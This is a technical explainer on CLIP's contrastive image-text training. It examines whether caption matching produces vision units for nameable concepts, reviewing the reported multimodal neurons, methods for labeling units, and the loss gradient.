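# Why contrastive image-text training pushes vision encoders toward nameable concepts

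## Contrastive image-text training and the claim to be tested

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding. A text encoder does the same for a piece of text. Each embedding is a point in a space of several hundred dimensions, where closer points represent more similar inputs. A good vision encoder places two photographs of beagles close together even when hardly any of their pixels match. Programs that sort, search or describe pictures often use the embeddings instead of the pixels.

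Until about 2021, researchers usually trained vision encoders on images that people had sorted into classes. The standard version of ImageNet, for example, has 1,000 classes and roughly 1.3 million training images. Contrastive image-text training uses captions instead. It trains a vision encoder and a text encoder together, pulling each image's embedding toward that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The best-known result is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI announced in January 2021 and documented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). *Sparse CLIP* (2026) still describes CLIP as the default vision backbone of language models that accept images.

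Researchers have found neurons in CLIP's vision encoder that respond to the same concept in different forms, such as Spider-Man in costume, a drawing of Spider-Man, and the written word "spider". A common explanation is that training on image-caption matching all but forces the encoder to represent nameable concepts, since captions describe things people have words for. This intuitive explanation combines several claims, and separating them requires some detail about the training.

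### From web captions to a loss

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. The text is whatever accompanied the image, such as a caption, title or short description, so it is a noisy description of the image. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI searched for pairs whose text matched one of about 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query, to cover many visual concepts. Because the queries were themselves text, the collection leaned toward things with names before training began.

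The vision encoder in a CLIP model is either a ResNet, which is a convolutional network, or a Vision Transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and passes them through a stack of layers. The text encoder is also a transformer and takes the caption as a sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words). Each encoder ends in a linear projection, a single matrix multiplication that maps its output into a shared space of 512 to 1,024 dimensions, depending on the model. CLIP then rescales every embedding to length one, so the dot product of an image embedding and a text embedding equals the cosine of the angle between them, a similarity score between −1 and 1.

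Training runs in batches. Call the number of pairs in a batch $N$, the $i$-th image $I_i$ and its caption $T_i$. Write $f$ for the vision encoder and $g$ for the text encoder, each including its projection, so that the rescaled embeddings are

$$\mathbf{x}_i = \frac{f(I_i)}{\|f(I_i)\|_2}, \qquad \mathbf{y}_i = \frac{g(T_i)}{\|g(T_i)\|_2}.$$

The symmetric contrastive loss, which many papers call symmetric InfoNCE, is then

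$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_j/\tau)} + \log\frac{\exp(\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\mathbf{x}_j\cdot\mathbf{y}_i/\tau)}\right].$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to caption $i$ when it has to pick one of the $N$ captions in the batch for image $i$. The index $j$ runs over all of those captions. The $N-1$ wrong ones, called negatives, are whichever other captions happened to be in the same batch. The second fraction is the corresponding probability for the reverse task, picking an image for caption $i$ from the $N$ images. The factor $1/2N$ averages over both tasks and all pairs.

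CLIP was trained on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. A model that gives every caption in the batch equal probability has a loss of $\ln 32{,}768$, about 10.4, and a model that always gives nearly all the probability to the right caption has a loss near zero. OpenAI went through the 400 million pairs 32 times, or roughly 390,000 batches.

The remaining symbol, $\tau$, is the temperature, which sets how much a small difference in similarity counts. The model learns it during training. OpenAI started it at 0.07 and did not let it fall below 0.01. Suppose an image's own caption scores 0.1 higher than every one of the 32,767 negatives. At $\tau = 0.07$, the correct caption is about 4 times as likely as any single negative, and its probability is about 0.01%. At $\tau = 0.01$, it is about 22,000 times as likely, and its probability is about 40%.

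*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduced SigLIP, a model trained with a separate yes-or-no judgment on each image-caption pair in the batch instead of a choice among $N$ captions. Both losses treat every caption other than the image's own as unrelated to the image, an assumption that Zhai and colleagues call "noisy and imperfect". Among 32,768 web captions, several may well fit a photograph of a dog on a beach, and the loss still counts only one as correct.

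The formula includes only the final embeddings $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$. A typical base-size Vision Transformer has 12 blocks of layers, each 768 numbers wide, and these blocks affect the loss only through the final embedding. The gradient of the loss, which determines how a training step changes the encoder, therefore reaches the blocks only through that embedding.

### Units, directions and concepts

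Each layer of a network outputs a list of numbers, called its activations. A unit, or neuron, is one position in that list. For example, unit 244 in the next-to-last layer of one CLIP model gives high values for photographs of Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him and images of the word "spider" (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*).

A direction is a weighted combination of units. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. When CLIP classifies an image, for example, it uses the text embedding of "a photo of a dog" as weights on the coordinates of the image embedding, and the weighted sum is the image's similarity to that phrase. No single coordinate has to represent "dog" for this to work.

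A nameable concept is a property of images that people can identify with a word or short phrase, such as "wedding". The exact arrangement of pebbles in the corner of a photograph is not a nameable concept.

The method used to decide that a unit stands for a concept can favor concepts with names. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes two well-known methods. In 2017 Bau and colleagues compared the activations of units with image regions that people had labeled by hand. A later tool, CLIP-Dissect, compares activations with a list of concepts fixed in advance. Because both methods start with named concepts, a unit that tracks a regularity nobody has a word for can only get the closest available label or none. Many units are also polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, so a single label is wrong even when it fits the strongest responses.

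Partly for that reason, researchers often look for concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained after the first to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It might turn 768 numbers, nearly all nonzero, into several thousand with only twenty nonzero, one of which becomes active for pictures of lighthouses. *Sparse CLIP* calls CLIP's ordinary representations "dense and opaque", a problem that sparse autoencoders are meant to address. *ESSI* (2026) notes that researchers can label a feature by looking at what activates it, but that finding the features that match a given concept is harder.

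Each feature in the dictionary corresponds to a direction in the original activation space, and that direction can involve many units. A clean "lighthouse" feature is therefore good evidence that the encoder represents lighthouses somehow, but little evidence about whether any single unit does.

### The claim in four steps

A loose version of the explanation appeared with the first reports of these units. Goh and colleagues suggested that abstract visual features might be the natural result of aligning vision with text. They reasoned that language models learn abstract features for topics, so if the two encoders have to agree, either the text encoder must lose those features or the vision encoder must develop counterparts. In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) offered, as an intuition, the version based on the matching task. They supported it with several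 features they saw in CLIP-trained Vision Transformers but not in ones trained only as image classifiers. However, the two kinds of model differ in training data and loss as well as in the use of captions, so the comparison doesn't show whether the matching task produced those features. By 2026 the idea had reached textbooks. Buchanan and colleagues write that grounding in language gives CLIP features for "high-level concepts beyond appearance alone".

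Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. A low loss requires telling an image's own caption from the other captions in the batch.
2. The image embedding must therefore carry what captions describe.
3. Captions are built from words, so the features of the image embedding line up with nameable concepts.
4. Individual units inside the vision encoder therefore come to stand for concepts.

The first step does little more than restate the formula in words. Each later inference needs its own support, because the truth of one step doesn't guarantee the next.

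If a photograph is captioned "two giraffes to the left of an acacia at dusk" and no other caption in the batch mentions giraffes, an embedding that encodes only "giraffe" is enough to pick the right caption. It can omit the number of animals, the tree, the light and the word "left" with almost no increase in the loss. Over hundreds of thousands of batches, other giraffe captions will occasionally appear and create some pressure to encode more, but how much more is an empirical question. Buchanan and colleagues warn that this kind of training can reward shortcuts, which leave models weak on word order, spatial layout and which attribute belongs to which object.

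Even if the embedding carries everything in the caption, it need not contain a feature for each concept. The text encoder compresses the whole caption into one vector, and no term of the loss refers to a single word. In principle, a vision encoder could learn unrelated codes for "red car" and "red dress" and match both captions perfectly without any direction for "red". This seems unlikely with 400 million captions that keep recombining the same words, because one reusable feature for "red" would replace many separate codes. But that argument depends on what is easy for networks to learn, which the loss formula alone does not establish.

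Follow-up work mentioned by Buchanan and colleagues gives some indirect support for the importance of words. In that work, simple bag-of-words features, which record a caption's words but not their order, served well enough on the text side. However, words are not always concepts. Goh and colleagues found a unit in CLIP that detects "-ing" and seems to respond to other strings roughly according to how similar their spelling is. This hardly counts as a concept in the sense people mean when they talk about a "Spider-Man" unit.

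The step from features to single units has the clearest counterexample. In OpenAI's March 2021 post *Multimodal neurons*, researchers described running their own photographs through CLIP. The model could often recognize that a picture came from San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighborhood. The researchers searched for a "San Francisco" unit and did not find one, nor did the city seem to break down neatly into units for things like "California" and "city". They guessed that the information sits in a direction or in some more complicated structure. Goh and colleagues also report that the vast majority of people CLIP models can recognize have no unit of their own and are represented by a combination of units. For example, a unit that responds most strongly to Donald Trump also responds more weakly to Mike Pence and helps to represent him.

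Concept structure can also appear without captions. Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, looked at whether embeddings follow the hierarchy of concepts, so that a general concept lies closer to the concepts under it than to those on other branches. For images, this held approximately in the raw pixels and in the output of a CLIP vision encoder with random weights. For text, it held only after contrastive training. Such structure in a trained vision encoder is therefore weak evidence that captions produced it, unless someone has also checked the same encoder before training or a comparable one trained without captions.

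## The conceptual units reported in CLIP

### Unit 244 and the first catalogue

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (March 2021) reported the first of the observations that the four-step argument is meant to explain. Its best-known example is the Spider-Man unit, unit 244 of RN50x4, one of CLIP's ResNets. The unit responds both to a man in a costume and to the printed word "spider", which share almost no visual features. Goh and colleagues compared it with a unit from Inception v1, an older network trained to classify photographs. The Inception unit responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

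"Text" here means writing visible in the image, because the vision encoder never receives the caption. The comparison with Inception follows an older one from neuroscience. In 2005, Quiroga and colleagues described neurons in human patients that responded to photographs and sketches of Halle Berry and to her written name.

Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov came across unit 244 while looking through dataset examples, which are the images in a large collection that activate a unit most. To build a catalogue, the team examined the last convolutional layer of the vision encoder in four CLIP models. Besides dataset examples, they used feature visualization, which repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels to raise a unit's activation. They also fed the models pictures of English words to see which words activated each unit. They then named the units and sorted them into families by hand.

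When a unit responds to faces, logos and words, ordinary feature visualization can't easily show all of them in one image. The team trained a simple classifier to recognize a theme, such as faces or logos, from CLIP's lower layers, and used it to steer the image toward that theme. This gives a separate picture for each theme. But because the researcher chooses the theme, a face in the "face" picture is not independent evidence that the unit prefers faces.

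Three families received the closest study:

- **Person units** respond to one public figure and, more weakly, to associated people and things. A Jesus unit responds to crosses, crowns of thorns, paintings of him and his written name. Donald Trump was the only person with a unit in every model. Which other people had one varied between models, and seemed to depend on how often they appeared in the data and how strongly people reacted to them.
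- **Region units** respond to a place through its country and city names, architecture, clothing, wildlife and the faces of its people. Many also respond to the right part of an unlabeled world map. They range in size from the Northern Hemisphere to the US West Coast. Every model had an Australia unit, but not every model had one for the United Kingdom.
- **Emotion units** respond to facial expressions, body language and words. The happiness unit responds to smiles and to "joy", and the surprise unit to "OMG!". Less common emotions seem to be combinations, so that "bored" comes out as roughly "relaxed" plus "grumpy".

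OpenAI's summary of the work also describes units that appear to count objects, units for art styles and one for signs of digital editing. It lists an "immigration" unit that responds to Latin America and a "Middle East" unit associated with terrorism. These units match the associations on English-language web pages in 2019, when OpenAI collected the data, more closely than they match dictionary definitions.

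### Below the strongest responses

For a few units, the team examined more than the top images. They collected about 650 images that activated the Trump unit to different degrees, then sorted them into categories without seeing the activations. Among images more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% were related to Trump. The unit responded more weakly to photographs of his close associates and negatively to photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. This is much better evidence than the top images alone, because it shows what share of the images at each activation level fits the label.

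The same method gave a less consistent result for an Africa unit that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana". Its highest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols. At medium activations, which are far more common, the images mostly showed people of African descent. "Ethnicity" would therefore fit most of the images that activate the unit better than "country", the label suggested by the top images alone.

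Goh and colleagues also checked a sample of 50 units and judged 76% of them interpretable (95% confidence interval: 64% to 88%). Another 18% were polysemantic but had recognizable parts, and 6% made no sense to them. "Interpretable" is a broader category than "conceptual", since a unit for one kind of object or one color would qualify. Region units alone are estimated at 2.5% of the layer in RN50x4, where 64 units had only explicitly geographic words among their five most activating words. Under looser definitions, the share was 4% to 8%.

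Some of the polysemantic units respond to concepts that have little in common except strings of letters in their names. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues did not rule out coincidence. If the pattern is real, spelling can help determine which concepts share a unit, which a simple account based on meaning would not predict.

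### Synthesized images for transformer units

Ghiasi and colleagues studied CLIP's Vision Transformers. A transformer keeps a separate list of activations for each image patch, so each unit has one activation per patch. To picture what unit $i$ in layer $\ell$ responds to, they searched for an image $x$ that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

$$\sum_k\Big[\sum_p a_{\ell,i,p}\big(A_k(x)\big)-\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}\big(A_k(x)\big)\Big].$$

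Here $a_{\ell,i,p}$ is the unit's activation at patch $p$, and $A_k(x)$ is a randomly altered copy of the image. Total variation (TV) sums the differences between neighboring pixels, so subtracting it favors smooth images, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. The search starts from random noise and takes 400 gradient steps. Each step shifts, recolors and adds noise to eight copies of the image, and the added noise fades out by the end of the search. Without these alterations, the search tends to find fine-grained patterns that activate the unit but that people can't interpret.

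Ghiasi and colleagues applied the method to the 3,072 units inside each block's feed-forward layer, which gave clearer pictures than the attention layers' keys and queries. They then placed each synthesized image beside the ImageNet images that activate the unit most. Comparing the two can change how a unit is interpreted. One unit's synthesized image shows a crowd of people, but its top photographs also show many copies of other objects, so they concluded that the unit responds to repetition.

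| Proposed concept | Synthesized image | Most activating ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Morbidity | Skulls and tombstones | Bloody weapons, zombies, skeletons |
| Music | A disco ball | Boomboxes, speakers, a record player, a performer |
| "From above" | A view from a height | Views from a height |
| Repeated objects | A crowd of people | Many copies of one kind of object |
| Before and after, or step by step | Sharp boundaries | Adjacent pictures of an airport; an iPod being taken apart |

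The morbidity and music units are in layer 10 of 12, and the before-and-after unit is in layer 5. Ghiasi and colleagues reported that units in transformers trained as image classifiers detect single objects or common backgrounds instead of categories like these.

Their explanation has three parts. First, picking the right caption from a list should "intuitively" require features for prepositions, adjectives and other modifying phrases as well as for nouns. Second, the space of possible captions is much larger than ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a good model needs some higher-level way to organize the objects it recognizes. Third, captions on the web often describe more than a class label does. Only the first part concerns the matching task, since the other two concern the text and would apply equally to a model that learned from the same captions through a different loss.

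### How far the examples go

Ghiasi and colleagues chose their examples by eye and did not report how many units they inspected or how many looked conceptual. A 12-block transformer with 3,072 units per block has 36,864 units, so a handful of striking ones could appear even if nearly all the rest responded to textures and single objects. For the morbidity and music units, the published figure shows seven of the ten most activating images, so the images were also selected.

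Some of the names also make the interpretations sound more certain than they are. A unit that responds to straight seams between adjacent pictures would have the same top images as one that responds to "before and after". Ghiasi and colleagues write only that the unit "might be responsible" for detecting such captions. Testing it on images with seams but no sequence, such as pages from a product catalogue, would help to distinguish the two possibilities.

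A unit's top images show only its strongest responses. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, so the top ten are 0.02% of it. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) examined a wider range of images for some of the most interpretable units in two ResNet classifiers. The labels fit images from the top 0.1% quite well, but many images in the top 1% and top 5% showed other things that were only loosely related. Labels for colors held up better than labels for higher-level concepts. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable, since a collection with only a few dozen pictures of a concept can't fill the top 1% with it, but ten images are still weak evidence of a unit's usual behavior.

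The contrast with classifiers is weaker still. The models were trained on different data, and showing that classifiers lack conceptual units would take a systematic search. When Oikarinen and Weng labeled units in an ImageNet-trained transformer, the clearest ones responded to places such as kitchens and highways, even though ImageNet's labels mostly name objects. In an ImageNet-trained ResNet, they found units that they labeled "graduating" and "nursery". Ghiasi and colleagues might count a kitchen as a common background, but "graduating" is hard to describe as either a background or a single object.

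A fairer comparison picks units at random and has them judged by people who don't know which model they come from. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, did this for nine models, with 84 units from each. Participants saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it least, then chose which of two new images belonged with the strong group. Guessing would give 50%, and people got about 80% right for every model. Results for the CLIP models differed little, if at all, from those for ordinary models, both for ResNet-50s and for transformers.

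The 80% accuracy also depended on using test images with extreme activations. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on the ordinary ResNet-50 and the CLIP one with less extreme images. They took the strongly activating image from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top, and the weakly activating one from a similarly milder point at the low end. Accuracy dropped sharply for both models.

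These results are evidence against the idea that captions make a network's units easier to understand in general, but they are less informative about conceptual units in particular. Participants could succeed by matching colors or textures without having a name for anything, and the test images came from ImageNet, which offers little chance to see a unit respond to comics or printed words. The random sample also covered many layers, while Goh and colleagues studied only the last convolutional layer. In both CLIP models, units in later layers were clearly easier to understand than units in earlier ones, a pattern that was much weaker in the same architectures trained on ImageNet. This is consistent with conceptual units being concentrated near the end of CLIP's vision encoder.

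Zimmermann and colleagues also left synthesized images of transformer units out of their experiment because they doubted the method of Ghiasi and colleagues. They argued that its added noise amounts to a random search for activating images, and reported that the images became unintelligible when they reduced the noise. This objection weakens the case for the morbidity and music units but doesn't eliminate it, because the evidence for them also includes real photographs.

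### Labeling units automatically

Nobody can inspect tens of thousands of units by hand, so researchers have automated the labeling. Network Dissection (Bau et al.) marks the image regions where a unit's activation is in its top 0.5%. It gives the unit a concept's label if these regions overlap the hand-labeled regions for that concept by more than 4% of their combined area.

CLIP-Dissect replaces the hand-labeled regions with CLIP. It works in three steps:

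1. CLIP computes the similarity between each image in a collection and each entry in a word list, usually the 20,000 most common English words.
2. The network under study processes the same images, and the program records the unit's activation for each one.
3. The program picks the word that best fits the images that activate the unit most.

For a word $t$ and the set $B_k$ of images that most activate unit $k$, the basic score is

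$$\log p(t\mid B_k)-\lambda\log p(t).$$

The first term is the log-probability, according to CLIP, that the word describes all the images in $B_k$. The second is based on the average of that probability over the units in the layer, and it lowers the score of words that fit almost everything. With $\lambda=1$ the score is the pointwise mutual information between word and images, which is the logarithm of how much more probable the word is for these images than in general. Oikarinen and Weng preferred a version that uses each unit's top 100 images and gives less weight to lower-ranked ones.

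CLIP-Dissect picked the right name out of 1,000 for 95% of the units in the output layer of an ImageNet classifier, where each unit's correct label is the name of its class. Hidden units have no known correct labels, so Oikarinen and Weng had two people rate the labels of 500 randomly chosen units from two classifiers, with 1 for a good match, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for a poor one. The average was 0.655. In a larger crowdsourced test, the labels scored 3.57 out of 5, while randomly chosen words scored 2.61, so raters were fairly generous to wrong labels.

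Labels based only on activating images have a further weakness, which is that things often appear together. If most of the top images show a cat in a carton, "cat" and "carton" fit equally well. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, add similar images that do not activate the unit. For each of a unit's 30 most activating images, their method finds the image closest to it in CLIP's embedding space among those that activate the unit less than average. Cats without cartons would be typical results. If $\mathbf{p}$ is the embedding of the activating image and $\mathbf{n}$ that of its partner, both of length one, the method computes

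$$\mathbf{v}=\mathbf{p}-\gamma\,(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{n})\,\mathbf{n}.$$

This subtracts some of what the two images have in common. At $\gamma=1$ it removes the entire component of $\mathbf{p}$ along $\mathbf{n}$, and at $\gamma=0$ the partner has no effect. The method adds up the vectors $\mathbf{v}$, giving more weight to images with higher activations, and chooses the label whose text embedding is most similar to the sum.

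Nearly all the top images for one sparse autoencoder feature in CLIP contain both a spider and a web. Other methods labeled the feature "spider" or "garden spider". The new method labeled it "spider web", and generated pictures of spider webs activated it more strongly. However, the subtraction can remove too much. For an elephant feature, the partner images showed other animals from the same habitat, and removing what they shared produced the label "elephant tree". Setting $\gamma$ to 0.5 restored "African elephant".

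To compare labeling methods, Bouanani and colleagues generated images from each label and measured the unit's average activation on them as a share of its maximum on real images. The share rose from 31% with CLIP-Dissect to 34% with the new method for units in an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, and from 53% to 57% for one set of autoencoder features from CLIP. Scores should fall below 100% because the measure compares an average with a maximum. But the gains are modest, and for the ResNet units even the better labels leave most of the peak response unexplained.

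### When CLIP judges whether a unit has a name

Oikarinen and Weng also used the CLIP-Dissect score to decide which units are interpretable. With a cutoff of 0.16, 77.8% of units in an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 qualified. They chose this cutoff because the labels of units above it had an average human rating of at least 0.75. But the labels of units below it averaged 0.53, so people accepted many labels for units that the method classified as uninterpretable. Other criteria give very different rates. Bouanani and colleagues mention that only about 20% of units met the standard of FALCON, an earlier labeling method that also relied on CLIP.

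CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP as a separate model to label an ImageNet classifier's units, but the method becomes circular when the units are CLIP's own. Suppose a unit in CLIP's last layer responds to white fabric, and CLIP relies heavily on white fabric to match images with the word "wedding". The unit's activation would then correlate with CLIP's "wedding" score, partly because CLIP computes that score from the unit. CLIP-Dissect would label the unit "wedding" with high confidence, but the correlation would not show whether the unit tracks weddings. The same problem arises for a unit that responds to printed words, because CLIP's image-text scores also depend on printed words.

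The word list also adds a bias. CLIP's probabilities for an image must add up to one across the list, so some word always scores highest, even if it doesn't describe anything in the images. When Oikarinen and Weng used a collection without any pictures of dogs, CLIP-Dissect still named the exact breed for 46 of the 118 output units that detect dog breeds. Such a label is impressive when the class name confirms it, but a hidden unit has no class name to check the label against.

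This matters most for comparisons. Using CLIP's score to show that CLIP has more nameable units than a classifier would favor CLIP, because units score higher when they align with CLIP's text embeddings. Whether caption matching produces that alignment is the question under study. Scoring the units with a separately trained model such as SigLIP would avoid using CLIP to evaluate itself, but SigLIP also learned from images and captions, so it is likely to miss many of the same things.

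The 2026 contrastive method reduces confusion between things that appear together, but it remains circular because it uses CLIP to choose the partner images and score the labels, and SigLIP for one of its measures of success. In one experiment, the features under study and the partner images both came from a CLIP ViT-B/16. Bouanani and colleagues acknowledge that their method inherits the embedding model's blind spots and that they do not measure whether people find the labels useful.

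*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this problem by choosing each unit's label according to how the unit responds. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. The language model then uses the scores so far to propose a new concept, and the process runs for ten rounds. One unit initially labelled "pool table" responded more strongly to "weightlifting". On average, about a quarter of the final labels were concepts missing from the predefined vocabulary.

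CLIP is no longer used for scoring, but it is still involved because the image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, encodes its prompts with CLIP text encoders. The search also still favors nameable concepts, because the language model can only propose what it can put into words. The score rewards the strongest response, so the resulting description again applies to the top of a unit's range.

Zaigrajew and colleagues reported no results for a CLIP model in their main comparison, but they did include DINOv3, a vision model that learns its features from images without captions. For a typical DINOv3 unit, a picture generated from its label activated the unit more than a control image 94% of the time, the same rate as for an ImageNet-trained transformer. Evidently, a model's units can pass this kind of label test even if the model learned its features without captions.

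## How a training step moves image features toward caption content

The training rule shows part of what captions contribute to CLIP, which a catalogue of labeled units can't show. The gradient of the contrastive loss determines the direction a training step pushes an image's embedding, and that direction is made up almost entirely of caption vectors.

### The gradient for one image

Take image $i$ with embedding $\mathbf{x}_i$, and write $p_{ij}$ for the probability that the model gives caption $j$ for this image:

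$$p_{ij}=\frac{\exp(\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_j/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_k/\tau)}.$$

The image-to-text half of the loss for this image is $-\log p_{ii}$, which expands to $-\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_i/\tau+\log\sum_k\exp(\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_k/\tau)$. Differentiating the first term with respect to $\mathbf{x}_i$ gives $-\mathbf{y}_i/\tau$. Differentiating the second gives every caption vector $\mathbf{y}_j$ with weight $p_{ij}/\tau$. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the push on the embedding is

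$$\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\mathbf{y}_i-\sum_j p_{ij}\,\mathbf{y}_j\Big)=\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{j\neq i}p_{ij}\,(\mathbf{y}_i-\mathbf{y}_j).$$

The left side is the image's own caption vector minus a weighted average of all caption vectors in the batch, where each caption's weight is the probability the model currently assigns to it. The right side writes the same quantity as a sum of differences between caption vectors. Anything two caption vectors have in common cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

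*Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) gives a third version, which is multiplied by the total probability of the wrong answers, here $1-p_{ii}$, so the push shrinks as the model becomes confident. In the earlier giraffe example, the encoder gets almost no training on the acacia and the dusk once "giraffe" is enough to identify the right caption. The pushes balance on average over the data when $\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}/\tau$ equals the pointwise mutual information of image and caption plus a constant. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues describe this optimum in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024).

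For the text-to-image half, write $q_{ij}$ for the probability that the model picks image $i$ when given caption $j$. Image $i$ is the right answer for its own caption and a wrong answer for all the others. Adding up these contributions gives $\frac{1}{\tau}(\mathbf{y}_i-\sum_j q_{ij}\mathbf{y}_j)$, and the full loss pushes the embedding by

$$-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\mathbf{x}_i}=\frac{1}{2N\tau}\Big[2\mathbf{y}_i-\sum_j(p_{ij}+q_{ij})\,\mathbf{y}_j\Big].$$

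The weights $q_{ij}$ for one image come from $N$ different softmaxes and need not sum to one, so a component that all captions share cancels in the first half but not always in the second. Other images affect only these weights, and their embeddings don't appear as directions because, as *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning* (2024) points out, the loss depends only on dot products between images and texts.

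Even so, the loss can separate images from each other. *Mind the Discriminability Trap in Source-Free Cross-domain Few-shot Learning* (2026) derives the gradient for CLIP fine-tuning and tracks pairs of images from different classes over 200 training episodes. Their similarity kept falling in both CLIP and PE-Core, another vision-language model.

The encoder's output $\mathbf{z}_i$ is rescaled to unit length to give $\mathbf{x}_i$, so by the chain rule, the push on $\mathbf{z}_i$ is the push on $\mathbf{x}_i$ multiplied by $(\mathbf{I}-\mathbf{x}_i\mathbf{x}_i^\top)/\|\mathbf{z}_i\|$, where $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix. This multiplication removes the part of the push that points along the current embedding, because changing the length of $\mathbf{z}_i$ doesn't change the loss. Any new direction in the push still comes from the captions.

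### Three captions for a dog on grass

Suppose an image shows a dog on grass, and the batch contains the captions "a dog on grass", "a cat on grass" and "a dog on sand". Their similarities to the image are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, and the temperature is 0.05. Dividing by the temperature gives 6, 5 and 4, and the softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The image-to-text push is

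$$20\times\big[0.245\,(\mathbf{y}_1-\mathbf{y}_2)+0.090\,(\mathbf{y}_1-\mathbf{y}_3)\big].$$

If each caption vector is the sum of one vector per word, the shared words cancel:

$$20\times\big[0.245\,(\text{dog}-\text{cat})+0.090\,(\text{grass}-\text{sand})\big].$$

The push toward "dog" and away from "cat" is 2.7 times as strong as the push toward "grass" and away from "sand" because the cat caption is the closer competitor, even though the picture shows the grass just as plainly as the dog. The word "on" contributes nothing because all three captions contain it. A red ball in the picture would contribute nothing either, since no caption mentions one.

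### Whether caption vectors add up

The gradient formula is exact, but interpreting it word by word requires caption vectors to be additive, meaning that each is the sum of vectors for its words. Otherwise, the difference between "a dog on grass" and "a cat on grass" may point in a different direction from the difference between "a dog on sand" and "a cat on sand", in which case repeated steps have no single "dog minus cat" direction to reinforce.

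Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, tested additivity on the text encoder of a CLIP ViT-L/14, using captions that combine an attribute with an object. They averaged the vectors of all captions that mention an object to get what they call an "ideal word" for it, and did the same for each attribute. They then replaced each caption vector with the sum of its two ideal words and used the sums to classify images.

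| Text vectors used | Correct pairs, MIT-States | Correct pairs, UT Zappos (shoes) |
|---|---|---|
| Full caption for each pair | 7.7% | 12.4% |
| Sum of ideal words | 11.5% | 10.8% |
| Separate captions for attribute and object | 10.0% | 8.4% |

On MIT-States, accuracy rose when 360 ideal words replaced 28,175 caption vectors. The bottom row shows that the ideal word for an attribute or object differs from the text encoder's output for a short caption naming only that attribute or object. "Dog" in the example therefore means an average over many dog captions.

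This is decent evidence that sums are good enough for classification, but weaker evidence that caption vectors are sums. Trager and colleagues prove that the substitution keeps the model's top choice for an image the same whenever the best object doesn't depend on the attribute and the best attribute doesn't depend on the object. That can hold for vectors that are far from additive. Exact additivity requires the attribute and object to be statistically independent under the model's probabilities, given any image. It fails for phrases such as "green house", where the second word changes what the first one means.

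A plain sum of word vectors would also give "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" the same vector. CLIP's caption vectors evidently contain more than such a sum. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that they record which attribute belongs to which object, although matching between images and texts makes poor use of this information.

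If training moves images along word-like directions, image embeddings should become roughly additive too. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) tested this on images with controlled attributes such as shape, color and position. Sums of one vector per attribute value explained 40% to 60% of the variance in the part of the embeddings that linear classifiers use to read off those attributes, against 12% to 42% for a random baseline. But the scores were similar for CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, and DINO trains without captions, so partial additivity can also arise from other kinds of training.

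### From the embedding back to a hidden unit

Training moves the embedding only by changing the encoder's weights. If unit $k$ in the last layer before the projection has activation $a_k$, the encoder's output is $\mathbf{z}=\sum_k a_k\mathbf{w}_k$, where $\mathbf{w}_k$ is the unit's column of the projection matrix. If the push on image $i$'s embedding $\mathbf{z}_i$ is $\mathbf{g}_i$, the push on the unit's activation for that image is $\mathbf{w}_k\cdot\mathbf{g}_i$.

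Suppose $\mathbf{w}_k$ points roughly along "dog minus cat". The unit gets a push upward on dog images that compete with cat captions, and a push downward on cat images that compete with dog captions. The weight $v_{km}$ that connects the unit to input $m$ from the layer below is the same for every image, so its change adds up over the batch:

$$\Delta v_{km}\;\propto\;\sum_i(\mathbf{w}_k\cdot\mathbf{g}_i)\,s_k(I_i)\,b_m(I_i).$$

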